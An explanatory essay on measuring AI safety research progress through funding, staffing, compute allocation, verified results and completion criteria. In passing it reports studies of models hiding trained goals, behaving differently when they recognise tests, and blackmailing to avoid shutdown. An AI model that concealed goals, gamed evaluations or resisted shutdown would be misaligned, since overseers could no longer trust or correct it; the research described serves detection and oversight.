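# Measuring progress on AI safety research: resources spent, verified results and forecasts of completion

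## What it means for safety research to make progress

AI safety research is work on making AI systems, once in real use, do what their developers and users intend without causing serious harm. This paraphrases the definition used by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks academic papers in the field. ETO wrote its own definition because no authoritative one exists, and it asks readers to treat its paper counts as estimates. The definition covers research on explaining, monitoring and testing AI systems, and on alignment, which means that a system's behaviour matches human intentions and values. It leaves out most policy research, surveys of researchers and general improvements in accuracy. A narrower definition would include fewer papers, and presumably fewer people and less money.

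A safety research programme is a group of such projects with a shared budget and someone responsible for it. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's safety teams include ones for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), oversight, and automating alignment research.

Some researchers look for goals that a model acquired in training and does not reveal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such experiment by Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the scoring system that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know the hidden goal, tried to find it with behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internals, and searches of its training data. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on the training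 data, and the team without access to it failed.

A harder problem is how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains that a person can read a record of what a present-day model did and see whether it misbehaved. If the system is smarter than the reader, the misbehaviour may be too subtle to spot, so researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a change to their methods is an improvement. Hubinger, writing in late 2025, thinks that people could still check the behaviour of the models of that time.

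Researchers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping make a biological weapon. OpenAI sorts its results by threshold, with High below Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety document for two of its models, quotes the findings that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that Astra was the first model OpenAI released to outsiders at High for AI self-improvement. A test can succeed as research by revealing a dangerous ability, but the model is no safer until somebody acts on the result.

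Company boards are among the groups that need to know how far safety research has progressed. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that governs safety practice across the company (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

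Funders have to decide whether more money would help, and staff have to decide what to work on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes one person from each group. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's public research funder ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Regulators have the narrower task of deciding whether a given system is safe enough for a given use. A developer can present them with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

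### From inputs to lower risk

People who evaluate public programmes often draw a diagram, the logic model, of how a programme should lead to its results. The British government's guidance *Evaluation in health and wellbeing* describes such a model as a hypothesis. The Centre for Community Child Health in Australia spells out the hypothesis as a series of "if, then" steps: if the programme has these inputs, it can carry out these activities, and if it carries them out, certain outputs and then certain benefits will follow. For safety research the series needs an extra step, because a research result may be wrong:

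inputs → activities → outputs → verified outputs → lower risk

Inputs are money, staff time and computing power. Activities are what people do with them, such as running experiments. An output is something the research produces, such as a paper, tool, method or test score. A verified output is one that someone other than its producer has checked against a criterion fixed beforehand. Lower risk is the purpose of the research and the hardest of the five to measure. Inputs are the easiest to measure, so people cite them most readily in public claims. But an earlier quantity can serve as a measure of a later one only if each step between them leads to the next.

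Inputs can stand for activities only if the money goes to actual safety work and researchers can use it. Developers and critics dispute which computing counts as safety work. A team with a large salary budget can do little without access to the models it should study.

Activities can be used to measure outputs only if a week of work yields about as much as it did before. The yield can change if researchers get new tools or if they solve the easy problems first.

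How much research output counts as verified depends on how much of it survives an outside check. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, set out four claims to test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz also objects that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Even so, the arrangement is close to what verification requires, because an outsider will test claims that both sides wrote down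 before the work began.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when developers train AI research agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a high pass rate in review could result from either good research or weak reviewing.

The last link, from verified outputs to lower risk, is probably the weakest. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious damage and watch what happens. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the proxies imply. That judgement can fail even if every result is correct. Results that share a method or an assumption can all be wrong about the real system in the same way,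 so five tests with the same blind spot provide little more evidence than one.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in comparable situations from real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The sample is small, the test and real situations were only approximately matched, and the error was reassuring in that the models behaved better in real work than in the test. Still, a score that accurately measures behaviour in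 a test can misestimate behaviour in real use by a third of the scale.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Großmann notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that optimising for the measure can break its link with the goal behind it.

Risk can also rise while the research goes well. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that in early 2026 models were, by several measures, becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

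### Effort, findings and what remains

Claims about progress often merge three questions: how much effort people are making, what they have established, and how much work remains. Input measures track effort. Verified outputs show what has been established, as does earned value, a project management measure that values finished work at its budgeted cost. Estimating how much remains requires a completion criterion, the stated test that a piece of work must pass to count as finished, because the criterion defines the total from which finished work is subtracted.

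The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the work done on AI safety so far with the work that might remain. It uses rough estimates from AI chatbots, which put the work so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value near 10,000. Similar estimates came to 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, and 3.3 to 3.7 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon programme. So 10,000 person-years would be between a third and two thirds of the total work if AI safety is as big a problem as steam engine safety was, or about 0.3% if it is as big as rocketry through Apollo.

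The author estimates progress by comparing what each field had achieved after the same amount of work (steam safety in the 1880s, rocketry around 1950), rather than simply dividing one figure by the other. The author places alignment somewhere between the two and guesses that it is "about 10%–20% done". This is a fair way to make a guess, and the author labels it as one. But the estimate depends little on the person-years and almost entirely on a judgement of how hard the remaining work will be, so two readers who accept the same effort figure could put the field near the end or near the beginning.

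### Why safety research often has no finishing line

One reason is that people disagree about the required standard. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has said companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, sets a much nearer goal in *Alignment is not solved*, which is to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and aligned well enough that people trust it with the job more than they trust themselves. Russell and Leike could agree about every experiment to date and still disagree greatly about how much work remains.

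The word "solved" does not help much in defining progress. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith separates solving the problem from avoiding or handling it, and asks whether a solution has to be complete or permanent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety claims should require more stringent evidence as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to reverse. That seems sensible, but it means that the same research could be sufficient for a minor use of a model and far from sufficient for a major one.

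Großmann argues that no one can solve alignment once and for all, because human values conflict, change over time, and may change under the influence of AI itself. If he is right, "percent of alignment solved" is meaningless. His argument counts less against narrower claims. He accepts that researchers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and he wants people to set targets in advance because otherwise they can relabel almost any bad outcome as misalignment afterwards. Both points support using completion criteria for individual pieces of work.

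The other reason is that a problem that looked solved can return as models become more capable. Infobae reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the next generation of models may recognise that a test environment is artificial, even if it seemed realistic to the last one. Bowkis and colleagues add that more capable models can misbehave in more ways, so there is more to test for with each new generation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising tests, so Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a regression.

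Some results have lasted, though. Leike reports that "agentic misalignment" (cases such as a model blackmailing people to avoid being shut down) fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and had stayed there when he wrote. He also warns that this is alignment "on easy mode", while people can still read and understand what models produce. A completion criterion should therefore name the models it covers, so that a claim to have met it stays true even if the method fails on a stronger model.

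Some researchers want the field to agree on standard tests. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes judging tools for finding hidden problems by how much they raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of test models. Its author concedes that only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and that the set would have to change as AI does. A critic replied in the comments that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score on existing measures. The author answered that a real insight should let whoever has it solve a problem that nobody else can. The two disagree about whether researchers can name the important problems in advance. Researchers often can for well-understood work, but it is much less clear that they can for the supervision of systems smarter than people.

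### An invented programme

Suppose a company plans a safety research programme of ten work packages and budgets 100 researcher-weeks for each, or 1,000 in total. A researcher-week is one person's full-time work for one week. Before the work begins, the company writes down a completion criterion for each package. For example, one package might be a tool for finding hidden goals, which passes if an outside team uses it to find the planted goal in at least eight of ten test models.

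After the company has spent 400 researcher-weeks, two of the ten packages have passed, and the programme has established what their two criteria test for. The other eight have not passed, however much of the work on them is done. The number of weeks they still need cannot be calculated from the budget alone, because it depends on how much work the company has already put into them and whether they turn out to be harder than the two that passed.

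## Money and staff time

The invented company has spent 400 researcher-weeks of its budget of 1,000. Both figures measure inputs, and a company that wanted to look generous could quote the budget without saying how much is unspent. Real figures for safety funding and staffing also vary, often by more, because the people who report them count different things.

A funding figure can refer to a pledge (a stated intention), a commitment (an agreement with a particular recipient), a budget (a plan for a given period) or spending (money already paid out). The period also matters, because the total for a three-year grant is three times its average annual amount. Headcount includes everyone who works on safety, however little time they spend on it, while full-time equivalents (FTE) add up fractions of working time. Two half-time researchers make one FTE, and one FTE of research over a year makes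 one researcher-year. Either figure can cover only the safety team or everyone whose work relates to safety, which may include security engineers, policy staff and people who deal with abuse of the product.

Suppose the invented company spent its 400 researcher-weeks over half a year, or 25 working weeks. Ten members of its safety team worked on the programme full time (250 researcher-weeks), and 30 engineers from other teams gave it a fifth of their time (150). The company can truthfully report a safety staff of 10 (the team), 16 (full-time equivalents) or 40 (headcount).

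Figures for the OpenAI Foundation's funding range from $1.95 million to $25 billion. All of them can be correct, because they cover different purposes and periods, and some are pledges or forecasts rather than payments. The foundation is the nonprofit that received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defence against biological threats. It then planned to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026. In 2024, the latest year with public tax data, it paid out about $7.6 million, and the two AI safety grants that Observer names came to $1.95 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, puts the foundation's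 expected giving to AI safety in 2026 at $250 million.

### Safety staff at the leading companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, Parmy Olson estimated how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson (2026) called her figures "a rough estimate". The Indian newspaper Mint also carried the column, as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, with a summary that mentions a few hundred people.

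Mentat adds that the column does not disclose its counting method or define a safety role. Alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and policing abuse by users are different jobs, and the 373 could include some or all of them. The count also covers only four companies and, because it is limited to full-time staff, misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, such as the 30 engineers in the invented company.

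A public count of the field from September 2025 listed 15 FTE at OpenAI in technical safety research and 10 in governance. Olson's figure of about 200, six months later, is eight times that combined total. OpenAI may have hired some people in between, but different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The 2025 count included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and some of its team sizes are estimates based on the research those teams published.

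The 3.4% share of staff who work on safety is harder to interpret than the count of 373, because the other 11,000 employees include people who sell the product. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, found that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job advertisements in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Epoch warns that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. But if the companies fill those jobs, the safety share will fall even if no safety researcher leaves. Mentat notes a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff throughout, its safety share would almost halve.

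### People in the whole field

The September 2025 count found about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's estimate for 2022. The author searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 68 active organisations with a total of 620 FTE. Growth of 21% a year fits its history best. The author's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22% below the 620 counted.

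These numbers allow a rough check on the previous section's estimate that people have worked 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety so far. If technical staff had always grown at 21% a year, the total up to 2025 would be 620 divided by the natural logarithm of 1.21, or about 3,250 researcher-years. That is slightly below the range, and adding non-technical work would bring the total into it.

Readers of the count found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it effectively covered only people at safety organisations, missing academics who do safety research under another name, and that it left out several Chinese groups. The researcher also put the centre's own technical staff at 18 FTE, rather than the 10 listed. But someone at a Cambridge institute with 25 FTE on the non-technical list thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.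 One organisation also appears twice in the technical table, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The first researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the excess, which seems likely. The table includes only 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and using Olson's figure of about 370 instead would raise the technical total of 620 by nearly half.

### Grants and public money

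Manifund's bulletin gives the fullest picture of philanthropic funding. These are its figures as of November 2026, with the smaller funders added together:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
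| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, so giving will have more than tripled in a year if the forecasts hold. But many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

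Most of the 2025 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and there are at least three figures for what it gave. Its public database lists $324 million from its AI fund. Adding $85 million from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks in general, makes the $409 million in the table. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field. According to a footnote in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the total of its non-public grants is unknown, so even the $409 million figure could be too low.

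Other entries have smaller problems. The table overstates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI giving for 2025 by about $6 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the fund's money for that year went to AI, and the rest to biosecurity and other causes. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million by doubling the increase in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The table now lists $200 million.

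The reported size of a grant also depends on the period it covers. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the nonprofit Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, while Manifund reports more than $70 million over two years. Stan's figure probably covers one year. Using figures from recipients also risks double counting. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), announced commitments from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, so adding its $30 million to the table would count most or all of it twice.

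Public and private money also overlap. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million for some 60 research projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that. Manifund lists two of the funders in its table among the other backers. The £27 million does not include the salaries of the institute's own researchers. The institute is one of the larger employers in the field, with 75 FTE in the 2025 count.

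### What company accounts show

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and the companies' accounts do not show it. Epoch AI divided three companies' spending into computing for research and development (R&D), computing to run models for customers, staff, and everything else. It found that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs combined. Epoch could separate out staff costs for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, but even for them it has no figure for safety spending.

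Companies record a safety researcher's salary as a staff cost and the experiments as a computing cost, as they do for everyone else. To get a safety total, someone inside the company would have to label every salary and experiment as safety or not, and decide how to count work that also serves another purpose, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably.

The totals are also uncertain. Epoch took its Anthropic figures from press reports of the company's projections, which implied expenses of $9.7 billion. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale later gave $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Dividing a known safety budget by the earlier total would therefore have overstated safety's share of spending by 30%.

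Some of what a company gives up for safety is not spending, so it does not show up in any safety budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A delay like that could easily cost more than a year of safety salaries.

### The proposal to spend a third

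Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set the best-known target for safety spending in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. The version VentureBeat reported in October 2023 set the same fraction for companies and governments.

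Bengio and colleagues argue that the risks are very large and that researchers neglect them, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They describe spending a third on safety as comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They do not calculate the cost of solving the research problems they list, and they say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. So the third is a judgment about how much priority safety should have, rather than an estimate of how much money the research needs.

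The comparison with capabilities is also imprecise. A third of R&D spending for safety equals the amount for capabilities only if another third goes to something else. If a company classes all its other R&D as capabilities work, safety gets half as much. The broad list of research problems includes reducing bias and making systems behave predictably in new situations, which companies already have commercial reasons to work on. A company could get part of the way to a third by relabelling its existing work.

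Still, the target is far above present levels on any plausible definition. A third of Anthropic's R&D computing alone would have cost about $1.4 billion in 2025, more than twice all the giving in Manifund's table for that year. Olson's 3.4% is a share of all staff, so the share of research staff must be higher. But even if only a third of the employees at those four companies worked in R&D, safety staff would be about a tenth of the R&D workforce. To reach a third, the companies would need about 1,200 safety researchers, twice the number of technical safety staff in the 2025 count of the whole field. They could reach that number quickly only by moving people from other work.

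No leading AI company is known to have adopted the target, and an outsider could not use figures like Epoch's to check whether a company had met it. The target would also get more expensive to meet every year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian Express, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. A safety budget that doubled between those two half-years would have shrunk by almost half relative to computing. That matters only if the amount of safety research a company needs grows with its spending, which Bengio and colleagues do not discuss.

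### The case for measuring inputs

Input figures can mislead in many ways, but they are available much sooner than results. Results in safety research can take years, and experts often disagree about what they mean. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (AI that could match people at most mental work) had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Anyone who cared about the company's safety research could react that week. Its publications might have looked normal for another year, as former staff or their colleagues finished papers already under way.

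Inputs are also fairly easy to check. Companies already keep payroll and bank records, and accountants know how to audit them. The accountants would first need a definition of safety work, which is hard to settle, but much easier than judging whether a new way of supervising a model will work on its successor. Inputs also have common units, so a funder can compare the resources two projects use in dollars or researcher-years, but there is no accepted way to say how many tests for dangerous abilities are worth one interpretability tool.

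A company also controls its inputs, so a law or contract can more fairly require a level of effort than a discovery. If a company promises to employ 200 safety researchers and does not, it has plainly broken its promise. But it cannot honestly promise that its researchers will discover how to supervise systems smarter than people, and if they fail, nobody can easily tell whether the company was careless or the problem was too hard.

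However, much of the giving that funders plan might never take place if AI company valuations crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how exposed safety funding is to such a crash. Chen suspects that several of the largest donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One respondent reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude for the chance of a drop of around 80% within two years, but the respondent would have guessed higher.

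The strongest argument for measuring inputs is that a very small input shows that little safety research can have been done, even though a large one doesn't show what the research achieved. Two or three people at xAI, however talented, cannot have studied many of the ways a large model might go wrong.

### Two teams with the same budget

In the invented programme, two of the ten packages have separate teams that each use their full budget of 100 researcher-weeks. Team A builds the tool for finding hidden goals, which passes its outside test. Team B trains a monitor to spot sabotage in computer code, but it misses most of the sabotage that outside testers plant. Both teams spend the same amount and employ the same number of people, so an input measure gives them the same score.

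Team B's work may still have been useful. Suppose three of the remaining packages depend on the training method it tested, so the company is about to spend up to 300 researcher-weeks on that method. Before the test, the company gave the method an even chance of working. The less likely a good method was to fail the test, the more the company learns from the failure.

If Team B worked carefully, a good method might have passed nine times in ten, and a bad one never. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method works is now

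(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The company can redesign the three packages before it spends anything on them. But perhaps Team B used too little training data, or left a bug in its code, so that even a good method would have passed only one time in five. Then the chance is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

The company knows little more than it did before, and it must either repeat the experiment or gamble the 300 researcher-weeks.

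In the hidden-goal experiment in the previous section, one team failed to find the goal, most likely because it lacked access to the training data. The failure was useful because several other teams found the goal, which showed that the task was possible. If every team had failed, nobody could have told whether the methods were weak or the goal was impossible to find.

Team B has not met its completion criterion, because its monitor does not catch enough sabotage. Its negative result can still be a verified output if the company also wrote down, before the work began, what would count as a fair test of the method, and an outsider confirms that Team B ran one. Team B may be reluctant to ask for that check if its managers reward only packages that pass. If it keeps the result to itself, colleagues on the other three packages could spend their 300 researcher-weeks on a method that Team B already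 has good reason to think does not work.

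## Computing power given to safety

Research on large AI models needs computing power, or compute, as well as staff. Researchers have to train and run the models they study, so a team's results depend partly on how many chips its company lets it use. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment that aimed to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

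### A fixed amount in a growing company

Computing power given to safety can be measured as a share of the total or as a level, meaning an absolute amount. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", as of July 2023. This pledge is a level because the amount does not grow when the company buys more chips.

Suppose a company had secured 10,000 chips when it made the same pledge, and its total then tripled every year. That is about how fast OpenAI's spending on compute grows, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI. If the company gives safety 2,000 chips throughout, the share falls quickly:

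| Year | Company's chips | Chips for safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 90,000 | 2,000 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 270,000 | 2,000 | 0.7% |

A promise of 20% of the chips the company has each year would require 54,000 chips in the fourth year, 27 times as many as a promise of 20% of the chips it had when it made the promise. Some accounts of OpenAI's pledge did not make this distinction. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the new team as having "20% of OpenAI's compute".

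Even the amount pledged was unclear. In the example, the pledge could mean 2,000 chips running for four years, which is 8,000 chip-years, or 2,000 chip-years in total, which is 500 chips running for four years. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 people left, after its two leaders resigned. Days later Fortune published Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), citing about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still published research, including experiments in which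 a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas. The same source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had complained publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to him and that the company needed to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes. Kahn does not quote anything from their reply about the 20%.

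It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The sources were anonymous, though they agreed about the low allocation. When Kahn wrote, OpenAI had more than three years left to provide the compute. It had also said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that other teams used. Still, a company that planned to provide the full amount had little reason to keep refusing requests from the team it called its "chief basic research bet". For outsiders to check such a pledge, the company would need to state the number and type of chips, the dates, and which teams' work counts.

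### Anthropic's figure for one week

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Anthropic did so on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. A single week cannot show a trend, but the company intends to publish its measurements regularly, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

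The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates in the previous section. If R&D's share was the same in July 2026, safety took about 3.6% of the total.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Business Times, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as safety's share of the compute used in research that AI leads or carries out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research on any topic. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range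 of 6 to 12% depending on the type of research, and says the compute went to "safety monitoring", which sounds more like watching models at work than like research.

If three of the reports are right, AI-led research leans more towards safety than other research does. For example, if AI-led research took a quarter of R&D compute and spent 12% of it on safety, and safety's overall share was 6%, then safety would receive only 4% of the remaining compute. If EconoTimes' reading is right, readers could not infer how AI-led work is split between safety and capabilities. Most of the reports support the first reading, but the meaning of the 12% is unsettled.

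The Business Times reports that Anthropic considers its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

Infobae reports another caveat, that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. Some of it needs people far more than chips. In the invented programme, suppose Team A uses 20,000 GPU-hours to train the ten models in which it plants hidden goals, while another team writes a safety case and uses only 100. Each team spends 100 researcher-weeks, but a compute measure gives Team A 200 times the weight.

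Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, can explain only a little of safety's low share of computing power. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. If Anthropic resembles OpenAI, leaving out its final runs would raise safety's share from 6% to about 6.6%. Anthropic's caveat can still explain much of the gap if capabilities experiments also tend to be bigger than safety experiments.

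Safety research can receive a lot of compute even when its share is small. If R&D took 60% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and the week in July was typical, safety compute cost about $360 million in three months. This figure is rough, partly because the same spending can buy different amounts of computation. By You's figures, it is more than four fifths of the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. You also finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, spending on safety compute would double each year even if safety's share halved.

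### Disclosures that outsiders can check

Anthropic measured its own compute and chose its own categories. In November 2026, three researchers writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. These "verified compute allocation disclosures" are mainly meant to help slow AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that without them a company could get around almost any restriction by using chips that nobody monitors. The reports would also show outsiders how much compute companies give to safety.

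*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with the company logging every job that runs on its chips, including the GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, the log also records the code, the data and any further jobs they started. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model ran and, unless the company has promised a customer not to keep them, the inputs and outputs.

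The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work in an hour. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on H100s, and everyone else uses 900 hours on a chip that is 2.5 times as powerful. Safety research accounts for 10% of the raw hours but only 4.3% of the converted hours (100 of 2,350). Skipping this step would therefore overstate safety's share at a company that gives its older chips to the safety team.

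Next, staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set it beside a second example, in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Example | After the shift |
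|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count customer use that feeds back into training towards capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would publish these figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios, estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random, weighted toward those that use more compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish in documents where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks they file under California's SB 53 and later moving to documents with stronger penalties, such as financial reports.

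Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the compute in its records as it claims and that the records leave no compute out. Dean and Larsen accept that executives could lie, that staff could deceive managers, and that a company could gradually come to classify its compute in flattering ways without anyone intending to mislead.

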